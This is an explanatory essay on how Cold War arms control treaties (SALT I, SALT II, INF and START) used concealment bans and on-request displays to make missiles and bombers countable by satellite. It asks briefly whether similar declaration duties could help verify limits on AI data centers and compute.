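# Cooperative display measures: how treaties made weapons countable by satellite, and whether data centers could be treated the same way

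## What satellites could count, and why treaties asked for help

Cooperative measures are duties in an arms control treaty that make one side's weapons easier for the other side to observe from a distance. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check their first agreements on long-range nuclear missiles, but a satellite photograph of a building shows only its roof. Treaties therefore came to require each side to help the other by leaving its forces uncovered, rolling launchers and bombers into the open on request, and building or scrapping weapons in ways that a satellite could see. Some people who work on AI governance now suggest similar duties for the data centers that train and run AI systems, such as declaring where each one is and how much electricity it uses. They hope that fewer inspectors would then have to visit. Whether that hope is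 reasonable depends a good deal on how well the older duties worked for missiles.

### National technical means

Diplomats avoided the word "satellite" and wrote "national technical means of verification", meaning a state's own remote monitoring tools, which it can use without entering the other side's territory. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, quotes a 1983 State Department definition that covers photographic satellites, aircraft with radars and cameras, and ships and ground stations that collect telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to its makers during a test flight. Satellites were the main tool. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the United States and the Soviet Union had both flown them for over a decade by 1972, and neither discussed them in public. American intelligence officials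 wanted no official statement that such satellites existed. A declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the American satellites, includes the complaint that no agreement had defined which means of verification were allowable.

The phrase first mattered in Moscow on 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the five-year Interim Agreement restricted the missiles' launchers. Neither agreement provided for inspections on the ground, because neither government would let the other's inspectors in. A State Department summary in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other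 side's territory.

American officials had some reason to think this would work. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite mission, part of a program called CORONA, flew in August 1960. Its pictures were coarse but good enough to show buildings, submarines and aircraft, and from 1963 a second type of satellite, GAMBIT, took close-ups of selected targets. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year. This was a much bolder claim than reporting that they had found some, because it assumed that the photographs would have shown any new complex.

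According to declassified memos described in The Space Review, officers of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operated the satellites, kept trying to "temper the optimism" of the officials drafting American positions. One of their worries was coverage. The satellites dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, and the plan around 1969 was for four flights a year of GAMBIT and four of HEXAGON, the successor to CORONA. In the most demanding case, monitoring an agreement would have required six of each. The extra HEXAGON flights would have photographed built-up areas twice every six months to look for mobile anti-missile launchers. That is often enough to monitor a building site, but it leaves many days when a mobile launcher could move unobserved.

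### Why the negotiators counted launchers

The Interim Agreement froze launchers, meaning the underground silos from which ICBMs are fired and the launch tubes on missile submarines. Neither side could start building new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs in operation at the time, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 operational or under construction, according to the introduction printed with the treaty in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021). The agreement limited the United States to 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union to 950 on 62.

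Launchers do no damage by themselves, but treaties limited them partly because the two sides could monitor them, according to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a paper for the Congressional Research Service. A silo is large and stays in one place. ICBMs at the time needed silos to launch, so the number of silos was a fair guide to the number of missiles ready for use.

Alternatives such as stored missiles and warheads were much harder to count. Lowenthal noted that an observer outside a factory can detect raw materials going in and work shifts changing, but cannot tell what the plant makes without seeing the product come out or having a person inside. Warheads were harder still, because once a missile carrying several of them is in its launcher, only physical inspection can count them with certainty. By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads, each aimed at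 its own target (MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The Minuteman III, for instance, had been tested with up to seven warheads, while the United States stated that it carried three.

The same reasoning applied beyond missiles. Harris's *Breakout*, a declassified draft written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quotes the agency's rule of thumb from the 1970s that limits on the quality of weapons are generally harder to verify than limits on their quantity. American officials had already faced this problem with the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. They could find its sites, but they argued for years about whether the Soviet Union could upgrade it to shoot down ballistic missiles. Intelligence analysts thought not, and some in the military disagreed. The dispute largely subsided only after a Soviet official conceded during the SALT talks that an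 upgrade would mean replacing nearly every component.

Harris thought, however, that negotiators were tempted to limit things they could verify even where other things mattered more to the strategic balance. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or warhead numbers, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting more warheads on the launchers they already had. Both did so, and by 1990, according to figures collected by the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States had 8,146 warheads on 1,656 ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union had 9,766 on 2,297, or between four and five per missile. A former American negotiator, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, objected that "launchers don't kill" and concluded that by the end of 1978 the two sides were negotiating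 about the wrong things.

That objection seems right about the military balance but a little unfair to the negotiators. Without inspectors, nobody could have checked a limit on warheads.

Counting launchers could also overstate the number of deployed missiles. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, the United States had to keep counting its Peacekeeper missile silos as deployed launchers even after removing the missiles, according to the fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*.

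### What a satellite sees and what it misses

An ordinary satellite camera needs daylight and a clear sky. Radar can work through cloud and darkness, but it cannot show what is inside a closed steel or concrete container. Beyond these limits, how hard a weapon is to count depends on its type.

Silos are easy for satellites to count because building a new one requires excavation at a new site. The Interim Agreement also barred any significant increase in the size of existing silos, which the two delegations took to allow an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent. A satellite may be able to measure a silo while the excavation is open, but after the lid closes, it can confirm only that the silo is still there. It can't show whether the silo holds a missile or how many warheads that missile carries.

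Missile submarines disappear at sea, but satellites can count them because shipyards and bases are hard to hide and every submarine returns to port. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that such vessels "cannot be concealed" and added that a high percentage of the Soviet ones were usually in port. A roof over the dock would block the view, which is presumably why the American delegation stressed in 1972 that the ban on deliberate concealment applied to berths and to submarines being fitted out. Satellites cannot see inside launch tubes, just as they cannot see inside silos. One Soviet missile, the SS-N-23, was to be counted as carrying four warheads, although the Soviet Union had apparently tested it with as many as ten. A submarine with sixteen of these missiles could therefore carry 64 or 160 warheads and look the same from above.

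Bombers are easy to find. An American B-1B is about 150 feet long and needs a large assembly hall, a long runway and guarded storage for its nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union used some bomber airframes as tankers and reconnaissance planes, and the United States planned to keep some bombers for conventional weapons only. The fittings that let an aircraft launch nuclear cruise missiles might not be visible from a distance.

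Missiles carried on trucks were the hardest to count. They can leave their base and hide, and they travel in sealed canisters that need little supporting equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment described a way to cheat, which it called "hot bunking," in which extra launchers take turns using a legitimate base so that satellite images always show the legal number there. The United States wanted the 1972 agreement to ban mobile ICBMs because of these verification problems. The Soviet Union refused, saying that neither side had any, and the American delegation settled for a statement that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. By 1990 the Soviet Union had about 240 mobile ICBMs.

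### Three kinds of help

A better camera does not solve most of these problems. In 1989 a Soviet general claimed that his country's satellites could make out details 20 to 30 centimetres across, but even at that resolution they could not see what was under a closed lid. The weapons' owner, however, can change what satellites can see, at much lower cost than improving the camera.

The least a country can do to help satellites count its weapons is not hide them. Both SALT I agreements prohibited interference with national technical means of verification and deliberate concealment that impedes verification by those means. An honest party can comply with the concealment ban simply by not putting up covers and disguises. The ban addresses the roof over the submarine berth, but not missiles that are out of sight in the ordinary course of operations.

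A treaty can go further and require displays on request. One side names a base, and within a set time the other side has to bring certain weapons into the open and leave them there while satellites pass over. The two treaties that used such displays were the INF Treaty of 1987, on intermediate-range missiles, and START. A display suits mobile weapons because it keeps them in one place at a known time. The treaty has to require it because few armed forces would choose to park their mobile missiles in the open for an adversary to see.

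Treaties can also govern how weapons are made and scrapped. A party can agree to give bombers with different roles visibly different features so that the other side can tell them apart (the treaty term is distinguishability). It can also agree to destroy a surplus silo thoroughly and leave the wreck exposed long enough for a satellite to record it. These measures have lasting physical effects, which continue even when clouds block the satellite's view.

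Along with these measures, treaties required each side to declare how many weapons it had and where, and to give notice of certain movements and tests. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but the other side could check it against satellite images. The Office of Technology Assessment thought declarations made deception harder because a cheat would have to keep every false detail consistent with everything the other side could see, both then and later.

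### Declared sites and inspectors

A declared site is a facility whose existence and contents a party has reported under an agreement. Any other site is undeclared, whether it is an ordinary factory or a secret missile plant. The purpose of an inspection depends on whether the site is declared.

Routine inspections go to declared sites, under a quota, and need no suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors check that the missiles on the list are there and that no others are. A suspect-site inspection goes to a particular place where one side thinks something prohibited may be happening, usually an undeclared one. The two types depend on each other. Frequent checks at declared sites push a cheat to build a separate, hidden set of factories, stores and bases, which satellites and suspect-site inspections may then find.

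Inspections were expensive enough to make replacing some of them worth considering. The American agency that carried out inspections under the INF Treaty cost about $40 million a year around 1990. Preparing a country's own sites for foreign inspectors could cost far more. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated a few hundred million dollars for some tens of sites, and tens of billions for many hundreds. Private companies would pay part of this. Inspectors might also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, which was one reason the office's study found unlimited "anytime, anywhere" inspections impractical. The study also described on-site inspection as a supplement to national technical means, not a substitute for them.

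### Data centers and compute

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings filled with specialised computer chips that work together to train AI systems or run them for users. The industry measures its size in megawatts (millions of watts) because the electricity supply limits how many chips can run at once. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. If each chip, with its share of the networking and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 150 megawatts available could run about 100,000 chips. The 150 megawatts is the site's capacity, and it may draw much less at a given moment if some chips are idle or have not yet arrived.

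Proposals to limit compute, meaning the capacity to carry out calculations or the total number done, rest on reasoning similar to that behind the 1972 limits on missile launchers. Training the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of compute, which comes from physical machines that need land, power and cooling, whereas a finished AI system is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Compute is therefore the part that an outsider might be able to count. Like launchers, however, it is an indirect measure of what people worry about. Better algorithms can get more capability from the same chips, much as putting more warheads on each missile let the same silos launch more warheads. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no binding international limit on compute.

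## The duty not to hide, and its exceptions

Both 1972 agreements contain the same three paragraphs on national technical means, as Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and Article V of the Interim Agreement. Under the first, each side uses its own national technical means to check compliance, and must do so "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law." The second bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means when they are used in this way. The third bars "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification," but does not require either side to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices."

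The ban on interference protects the satellites themselves. Shooting down a satellite or blinding its camera with a laser would violate the ban. Building an anti-satellite weapon would not, as long as nobody used it against the other side's monitoring. The condition that monitoring follow international law presumably left spy planes in foreign airspace unprotected.

In 1975 American analysts investigated whether Soviet lasers had blinded some of their satellites. A July 1979 State Department report on SALT I compliance, included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), attributed the incidents to large fires along broken Soviet gas pipelines. But according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense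 as that from a fire or a missile launch. Neither account includes enough data to settle the question, and the United States never raised the incidents with the Soviet Union.

The ban on concealment has more conditions. The concealment has to be deliberate, impede verification, and hide something relevant to a provision of the agreement. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, for example, so a roof over a warhead store broke no rule. The sentence about current practices also exempts whatever builders were already doing in May 1972, which favours the country that did more of its work under cover.

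Submarine yards show how far that protection could extend. The United States stated that the ban covered berths and fitting out, but the statement was unilateral and did not bind the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation later repeated a charge that Soviet workers had put canvas and planking over large parts of the yards that built missile submarines, including one on the Kola Peninsula. According to the foundation, which gives no source, the Soviet Union answered that its yards had covered their work areas since long before SALT I. The foundation concluded that the Soviet Union had made the agreement's central provisions on verification practically worthless. This seems too strong, because a submarine has to leave the yard before it can threaten anyone, and analysts can count it then.

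The negotiators also left "deliberate concealment measures" undefined, which at least one of them, Sidney Graybeal, welcomed. He worked on the SALT I talks for the United States and then represented it until 1976 on the body that handled complaints. In September 1979 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that precise limits can lead the other side to design around them. A precise list of what must stay visible would also have revealed to the Soviet Union what American intelligence was collecting.

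### A commission for complaints

Because the key words were undefined, the two governments needed a place to discuss what they meant. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty called for a Standing Consultative Commission, which the Interim Agreement also used. The governments set it up in December 1972 and approved its regulations in May 1973. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted, and they met in Geneva at least twice a year.

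The commission could discuss compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous," so a government could ask about something odd without calling it a violation. It had no judge, inspectors or casting vote, and each side decided for itself what information to hand over. A complaint therefore had no effect unless the accused government chose to explain itself or change its behavior.

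The commission spent most of its time on the details of carrying out the agreements, such as how to scrap old launchers. Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record that the Soviet deputy telephoned Graybeal at half past ten on the night of 18 June 1974 to say that instructions had arrived from Moscow. The two delegations met at eleven and established that the Soviet word "plants" meant the same as the American "major shipyards." They initialled the documents at a second meeting, which ended at a quarter past three in the morning.

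The regulations kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, said that the word "cheating" was used in the meetings and that the Soviet delegation tolerated it much better there than in public. But the privacy caused a problem at home. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the American public heard specific charges of Soviet cheating and only general assurances in reply.

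On the American side, an interagency group reviewed the intelligence and the president decided which questions to raise. The first compliance complaints came at a special session in early 1975. Graybeal listed eight American complaints and five Soviet ones. He suspected that the Soviets raised some of theirs to balance the American ones, and Buchheim agreed that they insisted on roughly equal numbers. Graybeal thought only one Soviet complaint, which was about concealment, reflected a real and legitimate concern.

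### The shelters over Minuteman silos

From 1962 to 1972, the United States put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over the silos of Minuteman, its most numerous ICBM, to keep the weather off during construction and modernisation. In 1973, as part of a program to modernise the silos and harden them against attack, it switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly the area of a tennis court. Between four and twelve of these were in use at any time, and each stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

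At most about 1 percent of American ICBM silos were therefore out of view at once, but the shelters moved from silo to silo. If crews worked at this rate all year, they covered between 50 and 440 silos annually, so within several years a large part of the force could have been worked on out of satellite view.

The Soviet Union told the commission that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment under Article V and that their use should stop. The shelters were a worry because they went up while crews had a silo open for work, when a satellite had its best chance to check the silo against the size limit.

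The United States answered that the shelters were there only because of the weather, so they were not deliberate concealment. It could also have cited the protection for current practices, since it had sheltered silos for ten years before the agreement. That argument would have covered the small shelters better than the new ones, which were nearly four times as large as the biggest old shelter.

In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as any it had used before the agreement. The Soviet Union replied that the smaller shelters also hindered its satellites. The United States said that it had complied all along and saw no need to do more, and the dispute remained deadlocked for more than a year.

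The dispute over the shelters moved again only when SALT II was going to count launchers for missiles with MIRVs separately. Minuteman III had MIRVs and Minuteman II did not, so the Soviet Union now needed to tell the two missiles' silos apart. In November 1978 its negotiators complained that the shelters made this already difficult task harder. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979 but still maintained that they had never been a concealment measure. An understanding attached to Article XV of SALT II then barred both sides from putting shelters over ICBM silos that impede verification.

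Nearly all of this comes from the State Department report, which the Carter administration published while asking the Senate to approve SALT II. The administration had good reason to describe old disputes as settled. At the same hearing, Senator John Glenn predicted that officials who had worked hard to sell the treaty would be reluctant to raise violations afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved complaint would do the treaty more harm. On the shelters, at least, the official account is not very favorable to the United States, which had to change its practice and did so only after two rounds of complaints.

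### The net over a Soviet test silo

In early 1977, at about the time the United States was shrinking its shelters, it saw a large net over an ICBM silo that crews were converting at a Soviet test range. The United States objected that the net hid the work from satellites and could impede verification of the limit on silo dimensions, much the same complaint the Soviet Union had been making about Minuteman. The Soviet Union answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to its work at the test range, but it later took the net down.

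The Heritage Foundation suggested that the net came down because the Soviet Union had by then collected the test information it wanted. This is possible, but the foundation offered no evidence.

In both disputes the accused government denied breaking the rule, then stopped the practice in question. Neither admitted to hiding anything on purpose, and the complaining side did not need an admission. The word "deliberate" refers to a motive, and a photograph of a shelter or a net does not show why somebody put it there. In practice, the word mainly gave the accused government a way to deny a violation. There is nearly always an innocent explanation available, and sometimes it is true, as it probably was for Minuteman.

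"Impede" works better because it describes the cover's effect on the satellite's view. It is also a lower standard than "prevent," though American officials did not always treat it that way. In 1974 they noticed a substantial increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons programs. According to the State Department, none of it prevented verification, but it might impede verification later if it kept growing. The United States raised the matter, and in early 1975 analysts concluded that the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding. The Heritage Foundation reasonably asked whether this meant some concealment was continuing. Apparently it was, and the United States could accept that as long as it could still count what it needed to count.

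Whether a cover impedes verification therefore depends on how good the other side's satellites are, and only the other side knows that. When the Soviet Union said that the half-size shelters still got in its way, the Americans could not check. The Soviet Union could have proved it by revealing how much its cameras could make out, but no intelligence service would want to. Graybeal thought that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. So in a dispute under this clause, each government had to ask the other to take its word, the accuser about the harm and the accused about its motive.

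### How SALT II and START rewrote the rule

The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Besides the understanding on silo shelters, the treaty made two changes relevant to these disputes. First, it let the commission consider "unintended impeding of verification," so a government could object to a cover without accusing the other of bad faith. Second, it banned deliberate denial of telemetry from missile tests whenever that would impede verification. The Soviet Union had been encoding some of its telemetry, and American officials had decided that this did not break the Interim Agreement because it had not impeded verification. The new ban still depended on the difficult words "deliberate" and "impede."

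START went further in 1991. Article IX, as printed in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, keeps the ban on interference almost word for word but bans "concealment measures that impede verification" without the word "deliberate," so a government could no longer justify a cover by giving an innocent reason for it. The article also drops the protection for current practices. It expressly extends the ban to test ranges, so neither side could claim that a net over a test silo was exempt. During testing, neither side may hide missiles, mobile launchers, or the link between a missile and its launcher.

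For telemetry, the drafters replaced general language with specific rules. Under Article X, a party has to broadcast all the data from each test flight and later hand over the recordings. It may not encrypt the data, jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store it in a capsule for recovery after landing. The article allows encryption or encapsulation on up to eleven flights a year, and a flight that uses both counts as two. Graybeal had advised against this sort of precision in 1979. Specific rules let each side design around them, but they also spare both sides an argument about motives.

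START also replaced the old commission with the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. If one side had an urgent concern, it could request a special session and propose a visit to the place in question. The other side had to respond within seven days. It could accept the visit or suggest another way of settling the matter, so access still depended on its consent.

Article IX then narrows the ban considerably by exempting "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and environmental shelters for any of the weapons that the treaty limits. The treaty includes no reasons for these exemptions, but the military ones are easy to infer. Unlike a missile in a fixed silo, which is protected by concrete, a missile on a truck survives an attack because the attacker does not know where it is. If its crew had to leave it uncovered all the time, the satellites used to check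 the treaty would also reveal its location to an attacker. Crews also need to practise camouflage in peacetime if they are to rely on it in a war. Environmental shelters protect missiles, electronics and the people who work on them from snow and rain.

For mobile missiles, the exemption removed most of the ban's value, because the missiles spent nearly all their time in bases and deployment areas. Other START rules limited the loss. Each road-mobile launcher had to be based in a restricted area of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in it. The garages in that area could not have room for more launchers than the treaty data listed there. Launchers could leave the surrounding deployment area, which covered up to 125,000 square kilometres (a little smaller than Greece), only to relocate or for an operational dispersal. An American analyst could therefore check the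 number of garages from above. But a launcher under a net in a forest elsewhere in the deployment area could be legal, and an extra, undeclared Soviet launcher would have been just as hard to see.

The exemption for environmental shelters weakens verification less at silos, since a shelter does not hide the silo's presence. The exemption is still broad, because Article IX sets no maximum size for a shelter and no limit on how long it may stay up. On a plain reading, the tennis-court shelters that the United States gave up in 1979 would have been lawful under START. The negotiators could probably accept such a broad exemption because START also provided for inspectors at the bases and, for mobile launchers, displays on request.

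## Showing launchers and bombers on request

The INF Treaty and START let a country keep its mobile missiles under cover most of the time but required it to display them briefly on request. The INF Treaty introduced this procedure in 1987 for one narrow purpose, and START extended it in 1991 to missile trains and bombers.

### A banned missile that resembled a permitted one

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet missile that most worried Western governments was the SS-20, which was truck-mounted and carried three warheads. The treaty did not limit the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile. The same plant, at Votkinsk, assembled both missiles, and their first stages (the sections that burn first) looked alike. The Soviet Union could therefore have destroyed the SS-20s it declared and hidden others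 among its SS-25s.

To monitor production, American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the plant's gates. They had to make sure that no SS-20 left inside a slightly larger SS-25 (Lifflander 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). But they could not find missiles that had left before they arrived, and the Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20s since 1977.

Inspectors could also visit the missile bases that the treaty listed, including any SS-20 base on the list that the Soviet Union converted for SS-25s. They could not visit other SS-25 bases, because the treaty did not limit the missiles there. Those bases already had garages for large missile trucks, so they were an obvious place to hide an SS-20.

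Displays were meant to deal with this gap. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate for approval, explains that the provision would help verify that the Soviet Union was not secretly deploying SS-20s at SS-25 bases. The treaty required the Soviet Union to show its SS-25s, which it was allowed to own, so that the United States could check for banned SS-20s. The duty formally applied to both countries, but in practice only the Soviet Union would have to open its garages, because the United States had no bases of this kind.

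### The INF procedure, hour by hour

Article XII of the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987) sets the rules. Each request named one base and went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each country, which handled notices between the governments. Within six hours of the request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at that base and move every launcher and its missile completely outside, without covers or disguises. The roofs had to stay open and the missiles in place until twelve hours after the request arrived.

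The missiles were therefore on view for at least six hours. A crew that finished setting up early could not put them away any sooner, because the end time depended on when the request arrived.

Opening the garage roofs was as important as moving the launchers outside, because a crew could otherwise have parked its SS-25s in front of the garages and left an SS-20 inside one of them. With the roofs open, a satellite could photograph both the launchers and the empty garages.

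The covers opened for satellites were garage roofs, not silo doors. Neither treaty's display rules included silos. There was little reason to include them, since START counted every deployed silo as holding one missile, so opening the lid would not have changed the count. START counted submarine launch tubes the same way and did not require displays of submarines either.

The side making the request could choose when to ask. A request made at midnight, local time at the base, guaranteed a display from six in the morning until noon. American officials could pick a day with a good weather forecast and several satellite passes in those hours. If clouds arrived anyway, they had still used up a request, because Article XII did not restore requests lost to bad weather.

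The Soviet Union also had up to six hours to remove something before the display began. On-site inspections allowed less time. According to the White House, the inspected country generally had to stop removing treaty-limited missiles from a site within one hour of learning that inspectors had chosen it. Article XII did not freeze movement before a display, so a crew could have driven a hidden SS-20 out of the base. But a satellite might have seen it on the road, and the crew would have had to do this again at each request. So the short notice probably made cheating riskier without making it impossible.

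The United States could make six requests per calendar year, at one base at a time. The right was due to end when a treaty on strategic weapons entered into force or three years after the INF Treaty did, whichever came first. The INF Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, so the right ended by 1 June 1991, which was also the deadline for eliminating the last SS-20s. Those three years included parts of four calendar years, so the United States could have made up to 24 requests.

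START was supposed to take over but did not enter into force until December 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. For about three and a half years, neither treaty gave either government the right to request a display.

### What START added

Under the INF Treaty, analysts used displays to check whether any missile at the base was of the wrong type. START limited mobile intercontinental missiles, which the INF Treaty had not done, so analysts also needed to check whether there were more launchers than the other side had declared.

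Article XII of START, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, allows each side seven requests a year. Each request can cover road-mobile launchers, missile trains, or bombers, but not a mixture. The display must begin within twelve hours of the request and continue until eighteen hours after it. This again guarantees six hours in the open, but gives the owner twice as long to prepare as the INF Treaty did. The article gives no reason for the longer notice. Trains and bombers may have needed it, since ground crews have to prepare a bomber before it can move, but the extra time would also have helped anyone trying to move an undeclared launcher.

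For road-mobile launchers, the requesting side names one or more of the restricted areas where the launchers are garaged. The areas must all belong to the same missile base, and no more than 10 percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers can be based in them. The garage roofs must stay open throughout the display. The launchers can stand next to their garages or halfway out of them, whereas the INF Treaty required them to be fully outside. This is a small concession, because a satellite can see the back half through the open roof.

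Only launchers that are in the restricted area at the time have to be displayed. The treaty does not require crews to bring back launchers that are away on routine movements. Suppose the treaty data list nine launchers in an area and a satellite photographs seven. The other two may be on the road, so the shortfall is not evidence of a violation. Photographing ten would be more significant, because the area would hold more launchers than declared.

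For trains, a request can name up to eight parking sites, with no more than two in any one rail garrison (the base where missile trains are kept). The owner must pull each train completely out of its shelter and leave it inside the garrison. Some shelters may be empty, because up to half of the deployed rail-mobile launchers may be away on routine movements at once. But the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, an official American commentary on START, describes a duty to give notice when a train leaves on a routine movement and when it returns. The other side would therefore know how many launchers to expect.

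A request to display trains could cover only parking sites that the owner had listed, so it could not show what might be standing on other tracks. In 1995, the United States dropped its remaining questions about a Russian rail garrison at Bershet' on the understanding that Russia would not keep missile launchers or their support equipment on certain nearby tracks missing from the site diagram.

For a bomber display, the owner had to bring every heavy bomber at an air base out of its shelter, including former bombers converted to other uses, except those it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations. It had to identify these exceptions within twelve hours of the request. The satellite could not confirm that an aircraft in a closed hangar was really under repair, but the owner at least had to commit to a number of exceptions.

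Comparing a bomber display with the treaty data also required care, because an extra bomber might have been visiting from another base. Visiting aircraft had to be displayed along with those based there, and visits of 24 hours or less did not require notification.

Including bombers made the procedure more even-handed, because the United States then had to respond to display requests at its air bases too. It never deployed mobile intercontinental missiles, so Moscow would have had nothing to request under a rule that covered only missiles.

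| | INF Treaty (1987) | START (1991) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on display | Road-mobile missiles with ranges over 5,500 km, which the treaty did not limit | Road-mobile launchers, missile trains or heavy bombers, which the treaty limited |
| Requests allowed | Six per calendar year | Seven per year, plus extras after some exercises and dispersals |
| Reach of one request | One whole base | Up to 10% of road-mobile launchers, all at one base; or up to eight train parking sites; or one air base |
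| Repeat requests | No separate limit | Two per year at any one missile base, parking site or air base |
| Latest start | 6 hours after the request | 12 hours after the request |
| End | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Position | Garage roofs open, launchers fully outside | Garage roofs open, launchers beside their garages or halfway out; trains and bombers fully outside |
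| Years in which the right applied | 1988 to 1991 | 1994 to 2009 |

### Delays, exercises and crises

The owner could cancel a display by giving notice if circumstances outside its control (force majeure) made it impossible. A severe snowstorm might qualify, though Article XII did not define the term. The requesting side kept its request and could try again. Article XII did not limit how often a country could cancel for this reason, so repeated cancellations would have been a matter for the treaty's compliance commission.

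Displays and inspections could not overlap at the same site. Once a side had designated a facility for inspection, nobody could request a display there until the inspectors had left. A facility due to hold a display was likewise off limits for a new inspection until the display ended or the owner cancelled it. The rule presumably spared bases from preparing for both at once. One could still follow the other, so a base commander who hid something for a display risked having inspectors arrive soon afterwards.

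Military exercises also interrupted the displays. START allowed each side to send its mobile missiles out of their bases for exercises lasting up to 30 days, no more than twice in any two calendar years. The other side could not request displays at the participating bases until the exercise was over. It could then send inspectors to account for the launchers.

For bombers, Article XIII instead provided an extra display after a major strategic exercise. Each country could begin only one such exercise in a calendar year and had to finish it within 30 days. During the exercise, inspections stopped at the air bases involved, and they could resume three days after notice that the exercise had ended. Within 30 days of that notice, the other side could request a bomber display at one of those bases without using any of its seven annual requests. The display let it check aircraft that might have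 spent weeks away from their bases.

The largest exception was START's "operational dispersal," in which a country sends out its missiles, submarines and bombers for real rather than for practice. Article XIV set no limit on the number or length of these dispersals. During one, the country could suspend most notifications and the other side's right to displays and inspections. That right resumed four days after notice that the dispersal had ended. For the next 30 days, the other side could request up to two extra displays at mobile-missile bases or air bases.

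This made military sense, since no country would line up its missiles in the open when it feared an attack. It also meant that displays depended on reasonably calm relations. Either government could suspend the procedure in a serious crisis, when each would most want to know where the other's launchers were.

### How much of a force seven requests could show

For road-mobile launchers, the upper limit is easy to work out. Each request covers at most 10 percent of the deployed launchers, and there are seven requests a year:

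7 × 10% = 70%

A country that used all its ordinary requests on road-mobile launchers, and never asked for the same restricted area twice, could see at most 70 percent of the launchers in a year. If there was an operational dispersal that year, the two extra requests could raise the limit to 90 percent.

The real figure would usually be lower, partly because a request covers whole restricted areas. If a force has 360 launchers, with nine in each of 40 areas, ten percent is 36 launchers, or exactly four areas, so seven requests can reach 252 launchers, or 70 percent. With one fewer area, the force has 351 launchers. Ten percent is then just over 35, so a request can include only three areas, or 27 launchers, and seven requests reach 189 launchers, or about 54 percent. Even reaching 54 percent requires enough different bases, because nobody can request a display at the same base more than twice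 a year.

Launchers on the road reduce the figure further. The 10 percent limit applies to launchers based in the chosen areas, but the display includes only those present. Article VI limits how many launchers can be away while moving permanently to another site, but not how many road-mobile launchers can be out on routine movements.

A country would probably also want to look at other weapons. If it used three requests on road-mobile launchers, two on trains and two on bombers, it could see at most 30 percent of the road-mobile launchers, sixteen train parking sites and the bombers at two air bases.

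Trains were easier to cover. START allowed each side no more than seven rail garrisons with five parking sites each, or 35 sites in total. Each request could cover one site at every garrison, so the other side could see all 35 sites with five requests, although some trains might be away.

Even a perfect year of road-mobile displays would not have amounted to a count of 70 percent of the force, because the displays happened on different dates and launchers could legally move between bases in the meantime. The same launcher might appear twice, and another might miss every display. Each mobile missile had a unique identifying number for inspectors to read, but a satellite probably could not have made it out. The INF procedure had a similar weakness, since its six requests a year could cover at most six bases, one after another.

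The seven requests could make it risky to keep extra launchers in ordinary garages, because the owner did not know which areas the other side would choose and had to be ready to open any of them within twelve hours. A country would have been safer keeping undeclared launchers somewhere that was not on the list.

### The public record of displays

There appears to be no published count of how many displays each side requested, or of how many the other side carried out, cancelled or refused, so it is hard to judge how well the system worked. START was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, so each side could have made up to about 105 ordinary requests.

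The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nobody used the procedure. Article VIII of START required the parties to consult each other before releasing most of the information they exchanged under the treaty, including notices about displays. Neither government would have had much reason to publicise a request that went smoothly.

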